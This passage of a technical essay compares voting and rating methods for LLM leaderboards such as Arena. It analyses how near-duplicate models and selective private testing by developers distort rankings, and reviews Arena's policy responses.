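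The repeated lottery differed most from the other three, and in both of the clearest cases the difference came from a few votes. In one, three weak models formed a cycle. RWKV-4-Raven beat ChatGLM by 20 votes, ChatGLM beat GPT4All by 2, and GPT4All beat RWKV by 2. As before, each model's share was the margin between the other two divided by the sum of the margins, so GPT4All got 20/24, or 83.3%, and the other two got 2/24, or 8.3%, each.

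Reversing a single vote between ChatGLM and GPT4All would have removed the cycle. Yet the cycle lifted ChatGLM to joint 13th place, above models from OpenAssistant and Alpaca that had beaten it by 28 and 33 votes. Ranked pairs and Schulze put ChatGLM 17th.

Koala-13B tied exactly with WizardLM-13B, which beat every other model still in the running. Picking WizardLM with certainty was therefore a maximal lottery, but the solver happened to return another, with 99.7% on WizardLM and 0.3% on Koala, and that placed Koala seventh. The other three rules ranked Koala tenth because it had lost to PaLM 2 and two versions of Vicuna.

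Lanctot and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries in particular, for their axioms and because they detect cycles. But the margins in the cycle they report from Arena are too narrow to distinguish from chance, and the cycle still moved a model several places in the method's ranking. Their case for lotteries is more convincing on complete data. On AgentBench, which tests 25 language models on eight tasks, GPT-4 again beat every rival and came first under all the rules.

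### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Soft Condorcet Optimization gives every model a rating, as Elo does, but chooses the ratings to contradict as few votes as possible. If $N_{ab}$ people preferred $a$ to $b$, it minimises

$$\sum_{a,b} N_{ab}\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{(\theta_a - \theta_b)/\tau}}$$

The fraction is close to 0 if $a$ is rated far above $b$, 1/2 if their ratings are equal, and close to 1 if $a$ is rated far below $b$. The constant $\tau$ sets how large a gap counts as far. When the ratings are well separated, the sum is almost exactly the number of votes that the ranking contradicts, which Kemeny's method minimises. In the first example, the best ratings put the models in Kemeny's order.

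The formula closely resembles the one for Bradley-Terry but penalises unexpected votes differently. In Bradley-Terry, the penalty for a vote against a model is 4.6 units of log-likelihood if the model had a predicted 99% chance of winning, and 9.2 if it had a 99.99% chance. In this formula, the penalty is about 1 in both cases. A model therefore can't rank above a rival that beats it just by winning more heavily against weak opponents.

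Lanctot and colleagues, who introduced the method, proved that if there is a Condorcet winner, the best solution gives it the highest rating allowed, so no model can rank above it. In the earlier example with five users and a copy, the method puts B first, as a majority would. However, the sum can have several local minima, so ordinary gradient descent, which improves the ratings in small steps, may stop at one that isn't the best.

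Gradient descent usually does well in practice. On real elections and other preference data, it ranked an existing Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases with up to 500 candidates, depending on the number of candidates, but in only 56% of cases with more than 500. On 865 sets of votes small enough to compute Kemeny exactly, gradient descent and Kemeny ordered at most 4.3% of pairs differently on average, whatever the number of candidates.

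Their largest test used Diplomacy, a strategy game for seven players, with 52,958 people and 31,049 games. The researchers split the games at random 50 times, each time using 28,049 games to rank the players and predicting the order of finish in the other 3,000. A game has 21 pairs of players, so guessing would get 10.5 pairs wrong on average.

| Method | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| Soft Condorcet, convex version | 8.05 |
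| Soft Condorcet, standard version | 8.10 |
| Elo | 8.34 |
| Copeland | 8.34 |
| Plurality (most first places) | 8.57 |

The improvement over Elo is small, about one percentage point of pairs, and probably somewhat overstated, since the two Soft Condorcet figures are the lowest points on test curves that rose again with more training. The convex version, which did best, has no local minima to get stuck in, but it lacks the guarantee for Condorcet winners and puts A first in the five-user example, as Elo does. So the result doesn't show that respecting majorities improves predictions.

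The 2023 paper reported that Copeland predicted Diplomacy results significantly better than Elo. That advantage disappeared in the later test, which required every player in the test games to also appear in the training games.

Elo also did well in more recent tests. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) studied how quickly different methods approach the true ranking when an algorithm chooses which programs to compare next. Elo was consistently reliable despite its theoretical faults. Soft Condorcet Optimization did about as well as Elo on simulated data and significantly better on Atari. None of these tests used votes on chatbot answers, where users' preferences may conflict more.

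### Nash averaging and deviation ratings

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) introduced Nash averaging, which is based on the same kind of game as maximal lotteries. It picks whichever of the game's solutions spreads probability most evenly across the models, then scores each model by how well it does against that lottery. In the A, B and C example, every model breaks even against the lottery, so all three score zero.

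Nash averaging can also rank models on a benchmark, using a game in which one player picks a model and the other picks the tasks on which it does worst. Copies of a model or a task don't change the scores, so nobody has to remove duplicates by hand. But the method may ignore most of the data. In tests by Lanctot and colleagues, it used only 4 of the 54 Atari games and produced a four-way tie for first place. When they compared seven prompts for summarising text on five tasks, it used only two of the tasks and ranked the Condorcet winner last.

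The method works only for two players with opposed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any number of players, so a leaderboard can treat prompts as a third player alongside the two competing models. Its method looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a way of drawing all the players' choices together at random so that no player would do better on average by always making one fixed choice.

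A model's deviation rating is the average amount a player would gain by always choosing that model, so it is never above zero. A linear program makes the largest of these gains as small as possible, fixes the ratings that cannot go any lower, and repeats this for the rest. The ratings are unique, and adding copies of a model or prompt doesn't change them.

This method is hard to apply to a leaderboard because it needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt, and Arena usually has only one vote per prompt. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) built a similar three-player game and used judgments from Gemini 1.5 Pro as the results, so their ratings no longer reflect human votes.

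### Missing pairs and narrow majorities

Majority rules use much less of the indirect evidence that makes Bradley-Terry practical. If two models have never met, the platform has to choose a margin for the pair. Khalaf and colleagues use zero, as if the models had tied. This can produce very bad results on a sparse leaderboard. If a newcomer has played only the three weakest models and beaten them all, it has no losing margin, so picking it with certainty is a maximal lottery.

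Filling the gaps with Bradley-Terry's predictions avoids such results. But if every margin comes from those predictions, every majority rule returns the Bradley-Terry order. A majority rule can only add information beyond that order where there are enough direct votes.

Lanctot and colleagues tested how missing pairs affect rankings of 20 simulated players with known skill. Maximal lotteries and the Borda count were among the worst methods, especially when players mostly faced opponents of similar skill, as leading models do on Arena. In that setting, Soft Condorcet Optimization came closest to the true order when at least 59% of pairs had never met. Ranked pairs did about as well when fewer than half of the pairs were missing.

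The lottery's other weakness is that a few votes can change it sharply when a majority is narrow. Suppose C had beaten A by only 51 to 49 in the first example. The lottery would give A 65%, C 32% and B 3%. If two voters switched from C to A, A would win that pair 51 to 49, become the Condorcet winner and get 100%. The same switch would move the Bradley-Terry scores of A and C by about 5 points each. The lottery is also sensitive to the mix of voters, which is why Khalaf and colleagues developed a robust version.

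Error margins are harder to calculate for the same reason. The formula behind Arena's intervals relies on scores that change smoothly with the votes, whereas a ranking based on majorities can change abruptly. An analyst can still use bootstrapping, as Arena once did. For the first example, about 80% of the bootstrap samples would contain the same cycle, and in about 13% A would beat both rivals. These percentages are only a rough guide when a contest is nearly even, and computing a Kemeny ranking for each of a thousand samples may take too long.

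### When each rule is the better choice

Copeland suits a quick check because anyone can verify it by counting wins, and it runs on very large tables. In the Diplomacy test, ranked pairs and maximal lotteries needed too much computation for 52,958 players. But Copeland often produces ties and is sensitive to clones, so it is a poor basis for a public ranking.

Kemeny is a good choice for a company comparing a dozen of its own models, with plenty of votes on every pair and no outside developers adding copies. It also has a statistical justification, because its ranking is the most likely true order if such an order exists and every vote has the same chance of picking the better model. The equal-chance assumption is doubtful for AI models, since voters make more mistakes when two models are close in quality.

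Ranked pairs or Schulze is safer for a public ranking that developers may try to crowd with variants of their models. Of the two, ranked pairs is easier to defend to a developer who complains that their model ranks below one it beat head-to-head, because the platform can list the larger majorities that overrode that result.

A maximal lottery suits decisions that don't need a full ranking. A service that routes requests among several models can use the probabilities directly, and a buyer can treat the models with positive probability as a shortlist. Khalaf and colleagues point out that the linear program can also include extra constraints, such as a limit on average cost.

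Where most pairs have few votes, Bradley-Terry or Soft Condorcet Optimization is more practical. A platform could still use ranked pairs for the top models if it collected enough direct votes between them. Ten models form 45 pairs, and each pair would need roughly 9,600 votes to distinguish a 51% win rate from an even split. The total of 432,000 is less than 5% of the votes in Arena's text table. Keeping up with new releases would be difficult because each newcomer to the top ten would need about 86,000 votes against the other nine, whereas Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 4,262 votes.

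## Testing what near-duplicate models do to the ranking

Most leaderboards have too few votes per pair for a majority rule, so they will probably stay with Bradley-Terry, which isn't independent of clones. Failing this axiom only means that adding a copy of a model changes the order for some possible set of votes. An operator can test whether copies noticeably change the ranking on its own votes.

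### Why a copy can matter

Procaccia and colleagues point out that copies would change nothing if all users shared one set of Bradley-Terry scores and votes were unlimited, because the fit would then recover the true scores.

Real users disagree, though. Suppose 40% of users rank three models C, A, B, another 35% rank them A, B, C, and the other 25% rank them B, A, C. A beats B with 75% of the vote and C with 60%, and B beats C with 60%, so there is no cycle. A developer then adds an exact copy of A. Nobody can tell the two apart, so votes between them split evenly. With 100 votes on each pair, the total wins are:

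| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 135 | 185 |
| Copy of A | – | 185 |
| B | 85 | 110 |
| C | 80 | 120 |

Bradley-Terry had B 12 points above C, and now has C 19 points above B. The order reverses because results against A now count twice, and C wins 40% of its votes against A while B wins 25%. The reversal couldn't happen if everyone shared one set of scores, because B, the stronger of the two, would then also do better against A.

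Near-copies that voters *can* tell apart cause a different problem. The better version may beat the other more often than their results against other models imply, which raises its score. In the five-user example, A beat its copy 5 to 0.

Copies can also affect the ranking when there are few votes. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that when users share one set of scores, a copy's effect on its rivals' chances of winning shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of votes per pair. More votes don't help with the other two causes.

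### Removing a family and refitting

A leaderboard can test for these effects by removing one family of related models at a time:

1. Fit scores to all the votes, then cross the family's models off the resulting order.
2. Delete every vote that involves the family, refit, and count how many places each remaining model moves.
3. Delete the same number of votes at random instead, refit, and count again. Repeat this a few hundred times.
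4. Compare the moves in step 2 with those in step 3.

The comparison is necessary because close rankings change easily. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that deleting two carefully chosen votes out of 57,477 changed the leader on one set of Arena data. With the second-place model removed, changing the leader took 38 deletions. Random deletions affect rankings much less than chosen ones, but they will still move some closely matched models by a place or two.

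Random deletion is an imperfect comparison for removing a family because it thins out the votes between the other models, which removing a family leaves in place. The simulation used to check for cycles gives a closer comparison. An analyst draws new votes from the fitted scores, keeping the number of votes on each pair the same, then removes the family and refits. If one score per model were correct, the models should move no further in the real data than in the simulated data.

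It also helps to record the change in each model's score as well as its rank, because a model just below a tight cluster can move up several places when scores change by only a few points.

The true order is known in fully simulated data, but these tests need a control too. In their 2026 simulations, Lanctot and colleagues added eight clones to eight agents and found that ranking errors generally grew, especially for the top three. But a list twice as long, with each clone right next to its original, is harder to rank anyway. Adding eight unrelated agents instead would have shown how much of the increase came from cloning.

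### What families do on real votes

In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues removed model families from a public release of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they looked for the family whose presence raised its rank most and the one that lowered it most. These families shifted models by one to four places.

Claude models had the strongest effect. They lowered 12 models, and raised 10 others, more than any other family did. Fleisig and colleagues think this is because the strongest Claude model took part in about 14,000 battles, compared with 10,000 for the model with the next most. Arena's current weights, which count every pair about equally, should reduce this particular effect. Some models gained from others in their own family. The other Gemma models raised gemma-2-9b-it-simpo by two places, and the other Claude models raised Claude 3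 Sonnet by two.

Random deletion accounted for some of these shifts, but the gains from the ChatGPT, Llama and Command-R families were larger than random deletion could produce.

The researchers also removed models one at a time and found that 42% of models ranked at least one place higher because some single other model was on the list. For 38% of the models removed, the effect was larger than in any of five trials of random deletion. If removing a model were no different from random deletion, its effect would still be larger than in all five trials up to one time in six, or about 17% of the time. The excess over chance is therefore real but smaller than the 38% suggests, and a few hundred trials would have measured it better.

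The range of one to four places also describes the most influential family for each model, so a typical family has a smaller effect. With about 3,600 votes per model, each score has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, which is enough to cover several places where scores are close together.

### Adding copies of a chosen model

Fleisig and colleagues also tried to raise particular models in the ranking on purpose. For each target, they searched the list for the model whose copies would help it most, then added up to ten copies of that model. A good model to copy is one that the target beats easily but the target's close rivals don't. In the example with three groups of users, C's developer would copy A, even though A beats C.

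The largest gain was 15 places, for a model that went from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average was 2.74. Models gained more if many others scored up to 50 points above them.

These figures probably overstate what real near-duplicates would do. The added copies repeat the original's results, so any luck in those votes counts eleven times, and the search favours originals whose results happen to suit the target. A real near-duplicate would collect its own votes, with different luck. The researchers found similar gains on datasets from a quarter to twice the original size, but they made the larger datasets by resampling the same votes, which doesn't average out the luck in them.

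Ten copies are also a lot for a list of 55. The same proportion on Arena's text table would be about 78 copies, and a platform would surely notice that many.

### Harmonic weights

As a defence, Fleisig and colleagues adapted a voting rule used in Nauru. It gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, so the order of candidates near the bottom matters little. Under the Borda count, by contrast, points fall by the same amount with each place.

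Arena's users don't submit full lists, so the researchers first rank the models by how many others each beats head to head. A model in place $r$ gets the weight

$$w = (1 - \beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

They multiply its wins by this weight and fit Bradley-Terry as usual. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the wins unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ makes the weights fully harmonic. The table shows the largest effect ten copies could have with these weights. The last column gives the share of pairs that change order compared with plain Bradley-Terry, converted from the paper's rank correlations.

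| $\beta$ | Average gain (places) | Largest gain (places) | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | 15 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 10 | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 7.4% |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer 0.75, which cuts the largest gain to 8 places but slightly raises the average gain. On these numbers, 0.5 looks at least as good to me, since it lowers both figures and changes the order less.

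A bigger problem with the method is that the weights would largely keep the top models in their initial order. If votes fitted Bradley-Terry exactly, multiplying a model's wins by $w$ would add $400 \log_{10} w$ points to its score. With $\beta = 0.75$, the model in first place would gain 82 points more than the one in second, while Arena's first ten models span only 26 points. The initial ranking uses Copeland's rule, which isn't independent of clones either. The gaps between the published scores would also no longer give the odds that one model beats another.

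### The red bus and the blue bus

Bradley-Terry also misjudges votes between versions of the same model. In the data that Bakshi and colleagues studied, these votes were 1.37 times as lopsided as it predicts. For example, it gave yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but the preview won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

The economist Gérard Debreu anticipated this problem in 1960. His example used two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers replaced with buses. Suppose half of commuters prefer driving to taking a red bus, and the city then adds an otherwise identical blue bus. Luce's axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus even, which implies that each of the three options would get a third of the commuters. In practice, the bus passengers would split between the two colours and half of commuters would still drive.

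A similar problem arises when people compare only two options. If the blue bus is slightly cleaner than the red bus, almost everyone will choose it over the red bus, but it will do barely better than the red bus against the car. No single score for each option can reproduce both results.

The correlation between related models that Ameli and colleagues allowed for would produce this effect. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two relatives and $\rho_0$ the correlation between unrelated models, votes between the relatives are more decisive by a factor of

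$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho_0}{1 - \rho}}$$

A factor of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 if unrelated models are uncorrelated, and to a higher one if they are correlated.

### Checking the result

Bakshi and colleagues classified every pair from public names and documentation before looking at any votes. They found 17 pairs of versions, 49 pairs of sizes within one generation and 119 other pairs from the same company. They then multiplied the score gap by a separate factor for each type of pair and estimated the factors together with the scores. These are some of the checks they ran:

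| | Versions | Sizes | Same company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result, without ties | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties modelled as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Repeated prompts removed | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Separate scores for each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| First four weeks of each model removed | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

The weekly scores matter because Arena shows new models unusually often, and frequently against their predecessors. If that timing had caused the result, the same effect should appear for unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other, but their factor was 0.99.

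The effect for versions depends heavily on ties. Voters declared a tie in 44% of battles between versions, compared with 35% between unrelated models. People often can't choose between two versions, but when they do, they agree more than the scores imply.

A newer set of 135,634 votes on 53 models gave factors of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. The set was too small to establish each factor separately, but together they differed clearly from what Bradley-Terry predicts. In that set, how similarly two models worded their answers predicted the effect so well that also knowing their family barely improved the prediction. In the older data, family still mattered after accounting for wording.

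The correction adds only six parameters, a decisiveness factor and a tie factor for each of the three types of relationship. On votes held out from the fit, plain Bradley-Terry left the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. The decisiveness factors alone reduced this to about 4%, while the full correction left the odds about 2% too far from even. Most of the improvement in predictions came from the tie factors. When the researchers fitted the correction to the older votes and applied it unchanged to the newer ones, the gain in predicting which model wins was too small to distinguish from zero.

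On the 1.8 million older votes, the correction moved models by 2.2 points on average, and no model moved more than 8 points or three places. No two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so the correction had little to act on.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a new version leads the old one by 50 points. Bradley-Terry predicts that it wins 57% of the votes between them, and multiplying the lead by 1.37 raises this to 60%. On a balanced leaderboard of ten closely matched models, the extra wins add about 2 points to the new version's score. On a balanced leaderboard of 427, they add less than a tenth of a point.

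The correction is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimates based on votes against other models had an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes were collected.

### Which result matters more for the order

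Fleisig and colleagues changed which models were on the list and found that families of related models move other models by up to four places. Bakshi and colleagues kept every model on the list but changed how the fit treats votes between related models, and found that this barely affects the order. These results are compatible because they measure different things.

In the example with three groups of users, votes between A and its copy split 50–50, as Bradley-Terry predicts, so a correction for relatives would not adjust them. C would still pass B, because adding the copy changes how much each model's results against A count. A small correction for relatives is therefore no evidence that adding a model is harmless.

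I still expect existing families to have a small effect on Arena's main table. The evidence for shifts of several places comes from a dataset with about 3,600 votes per model, and some of those shifts were noise. Bakshi and colleagues had about 28,000 votes per model and found that even methods with hundreds of extra parameters predicted votes only slightly better than Bradley-Terry. If users disagreed in ways that strongly affected the results between particular models, those methods should have gained more. But a small effect can still be a few points, which is enough to reorder the models ranked fifth to tenth. Neither paper removed families from the larger dataset, which is the obvious next test.

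Near-duplicate models are a bigger concern for smaller leaderboards. Arena's task-specific tables can have about as many votes as the dataset Fleisig and colleagues used, and each added model makes up a larger share of a short list.

### Giving a family one share of the weight

If the test finds a problem, a leaderboard can split one model's weight among all members of a family. Each vote then counts in proportion to the product of the two models' weights. Procaccia and colleagues do something similar for reward models by having similar answers share weight. In the three-group example, A and its copy would each get half the usual weight, and B would again lead C by 12 points.

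Sharing the weight doesn't fix the five-user example, where A would still come first because it gets credit for beating its copy 5 to 0. Excluding votes between related models as well would put B first, but it would discard about 11% of the votes in the data that Bakshi and colleagues studied.

Someone also has to decide which models belong to the same family. Bakshi and colleagues had to make judgment calls for 13 of their 129 models, including unreleased models with code names and a few whose family wasn't public. A company that benefits from having its models counted as two families will argue that they are different.

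### A rating that ignores copies

Liu and colleagues rate models through a three-player game that needs no family labels. The "king" picks a model, the "rebel" picks a model to beat it, and a third player picks the prompt. The king gains when its model gives the better answer, and the rebel gains when the king loses. The prompt player gains when the two answers differ clearly in quality, whichever is better. The rebel also incurs a penalty if it picks the same model as the king.

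The method looks for an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to that model. An exact copy of a model or a prompt gives the players no new options, so it shouldn't affect the ratings.

The difficulty is that such a game can have many equilibria, and copies can affect which one the method selects. A common approach favours strategies that spread probability evenly. With two different prompts and nine extra copies of the second, an even spread gives the first prompt 1/11 and the second 10/11. Liu and colleagues instead measure how similarly two options perform and spread probability evenly over the distinct ones, so each prompt gets half. (The deviation ratings from Marris and colleagues avoid the choice between equilibria altogether.)

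The experiment used 17 models and 500 difficult prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies, Gemini 1.5 Pro had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the game-based ranking even with 500. When the copies were slightly inexact, the guarantee no longer applied, but the game-based rankings changed only gradually. The guarantee also covers copies of models, but this experiment tested only copies of prompts.

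Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so its first place may partly reflect a preference for its own answers. The test also needed 544,000 judgments, eight for each pair of models on each prompt.

### When repeated prompts are real demand

Ignoring copies of a model makes sense, because a developer shouldn't be able to change the result by listing the same model twice. It is less clear that a ranking should ignore repeated prompts. If a thousand people ask for help with a cover letter and ten ask for a proof, a ranking for the general public should probably give cover letters more weight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes directly against the spirit of social choice theory, in which every voter counts.

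They do so anyway because, in their simulation, developers who tried to raise their Elo scores concentrated on whichever skill was most common in the prompts, and their models became less well rounded. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) adds that benchmark tasks aren't voters, so a benchmark need not treat them equally. That argument works for a fixed benchmark, where the designer chose the tasks, but it is weaker for Arena, where each prompt comes from a person who wanted an answer.

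Arena keeps some copies of its most common prompts and discards the rest. In 2024 its research group, LMSYS, found that many newcomers just typed "hello". LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how it limited the most common 0.1% of prompts to 25 occurrences each, which removed about 8.6% of the votes. LMArena's *How Many User Prompts are New?* reports that 2.1% of prompts were some version of "hi". It also found that users repeat trick questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", when a new model comes out, and that many duplicates come from the same person on the same day.

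These repeats don't all deserve the same treatment. If one person sends the same prompt twenty times, the repeats reflect only that person's demand, so limiting them is easy to justify. Greetings are common but reveal little about which model is better, and trick questions mostly show that people are testing the models. But if many people independently ask for the same kind of help, that is real demand, and a ranking meant to guide ordinary users should count it. A ranking of general ability could instead weight each kind of task equally, as long as the platform tells readers.

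## Setting rules for what developers may submit

A developer can benefit from submitting copies of a model even if no rival's score changes. Each copy collects its own votes, so one will score higher than the rest by chance. If the developer can release or advertise only that copy, its score will on average overstate the model's strength. The developer can do this without false votes or copies of rivals' models, as long as the rules allow more than one entry.

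### How lucky the best of several entries is

Suppose a developer enters $N$ models of exactly the same quality, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the highest score exceeds the true one by

$$e_N\,\sigma$$

where $e_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution:

| Entries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
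|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_N$ | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

Gemini 4 Argon's score has a margin of ±5 points on 27,193 votes, so $\sigma$ is about 2.6. The best of ten equal models with that many votes each would score about 4 points too high. With 3,000 votes each, the margin would be about ±15 and $\sigma$ about 7.7, so the best of ten would score about 12 points too high.

Both amounts are large enough to change rankings at the top of Arena's text table. A model with a true score of 1,501, level with tenth place, would score about 1,505 in the first case and rank sixth, or about 1,513 in the second and rank third. The 12-point excess is also larger than the 7-point gap between first and second place.

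Ordinary error margins don't account for selecting the best of several entries. For a single entry, a 95% interval lies entirely above the true score 2.5% of the time. For the best of ten equally strong entries, this happens 22% of the time, and for the best of 27, about half the time.

Variants usually differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If their true scores vary as much as the errors do, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, the top scorer of ten will score about 17 points above the average variant. Half of that lead comes from higher quality, but the other half is luck, so readers would still overrate the model by about 8 points.

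Sorting a list by score has a similar effect even when nobody submits extra entries. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 programming tasks. Two of its 173 entries tied for first with 79.2%. To estimate how much luck had helped them, the researchers repeatedly drew a smaller set of tasks, ranked the models on it and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on all the tasks. After rescaling, they estimated the excess at 0.9 percentage points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

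### The Leaderboard Illusion and Arena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused Arena of giving a few large companies this advantage. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. The team combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the site to find unreleased models.

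Singh and colleagues traced 27 private variants to Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google between January and March. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. The researchers found none from academic labs. Arena didn't require developers to publish the scores of unreleased models, so a company could test many and show only the best. But the researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained.

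In March 2025 they ran their own experiment, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objected that the intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so their scores were consistent with each other. With margins of about 20 points on each score, two equal models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But the objection doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this kind of random error. The gap between the two larger models is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real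 difference.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated testing many variants and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 in the main text. LMArena replied that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely the variants' scores varied. The formula above supports this objection, because a 50-point gain from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a 100-point gain from 10 requires 65.

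LMArena put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it falls to zero as fresh votes arrive. For 50 equal models with 3,000 votes each, the formula gives 14 points with the simple rule for error margins and 17 with Arena's wider published margins. LMArena's figure is therefore plausible, if slightly low, and 11 points is still enough to change several places near the top.

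The gain disappears faster if the platform drops the old votes than if it keeps them. Suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good models after 3,000 votes each, so its score is 12 points too high. If the platform keeps those votes and adds 2,000 fresh ones, the excess falls to about 7 points. Reducing it to 1 point takes more than 32,000 fresh votes. Dropping the old votes removes the expected excess at once, but the margin of error on 2,000 fresh votes is about ±18 points.

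### Who gets the battles

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some companies' models much more often than others. On its busiest day, one model from Google or OpenAI could take part in 34% of battles, while the highest rate for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Extra battles reduce the random error in a model's score, but they benefit the developer mainly by providing more real prompts to learn from.

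LMArena disputed a claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and put their share at 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about what counts as open. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models received 8.9% and other models with downloadable weights received 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

Retiring old models also caused conflict. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, but its official list of retired models included only 47. Retirement affected 88% of models with downloadable weights and 89% of fully open-source ones, compared with 80% of proprietary ones, a fairly small difference. Retirement can also distort the scores of the models that remain. In a simulation with four models, the prompts gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. Withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final order because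 its results came mostly from the earlier tasks.

LMArena denied favouring large companies in access to private testing. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as LMArena's system could handle, that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* did describe testing such models under anonymous labels, but LMArena's reply promised that a future version would explicitly allow several variants per developer, which suggests that the rule hadn't been clear before.

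### Llama 4 Maverick and the rules since then

A developer can also test one model and release another. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena, but the version tested there wasn't the one Meta had released. The blog post *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026) reports that Meta's materials called the Arena version an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality". Researchers who compared the two found that the Arena version used more emojis and wrote longer answers.

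Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the public version as a separate entry. In a statement quoted by Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, Arena said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also said it would change its policies. Substitution is a different problem from selection. More votes on the experimental version would have measured that version better, but would have provided no more information about the model people could download.

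Under Arena's policy of April 2026, a developer whose model enters the leaderboard before its general release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. The developer must also publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks, and must keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the released version differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again.

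A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these conditions and limits the list to developers' own foundation models that are available worldwide. It also drops a sentence that let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

The rules on selection are looser. Developers may still test several variants, with no fixed limit. They may withdraw an unreleased model before its test is complete, but they can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Since 18 September 2025, Arena has marked a score as "preliminary" if it tested the model anonymously before release. The mark stays until "enough" fresh votes arrive, but the rule doesn't specify a number. It applies to all developers. LMArena's earlier proposal specified 2,000 fresh votes, but covered only developers who had tested more than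 ten variants in parallel.

A label warns readers but doesn't correct the score. Arena can recalculate a score from recent votes alone. In July 2026, it did this for Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, keeping only votes cast since the start of that month. The policy doesn't require such a recalculation for models that developers chose through private testing.

### Why public copies can pay too

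Developers would still have an incentive to submit copies if every entry were published. Hays and colleagues studied a leaderboard where all entries are public and the Bradley-Terry model describes the voters perfectly. Each pair of models receives the same number of votes. Developers know which of their entries are copies, but the platform doesn't. A developer benefits when any of its models comes first on a leaderboard it cares about, such as the one for all models or the one for models with downloadable weights.

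An additional copy then gives the developer another chance at a lucky score, which always helps. It also competes with every model on the list, which slightly changes their scores and can help or hurt the developer. This second effect becomes small with enough models and votes, so the extra chance usually matters more.

Hays and colleagues prove that a developer benefits from submitting another copy of a model under two conditions. The original must have a real chance of ranking first on a leaderboard the developer cares about, and there must be a real chance that none of the developer's models ranks first there. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies of its model instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

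The theorem requires both many votes and an uncertain winner, which is possible only if the leading models are very close in quality. If there were a clear gap, enough votes would settle the order, and submitting copies would no longer help a developer.

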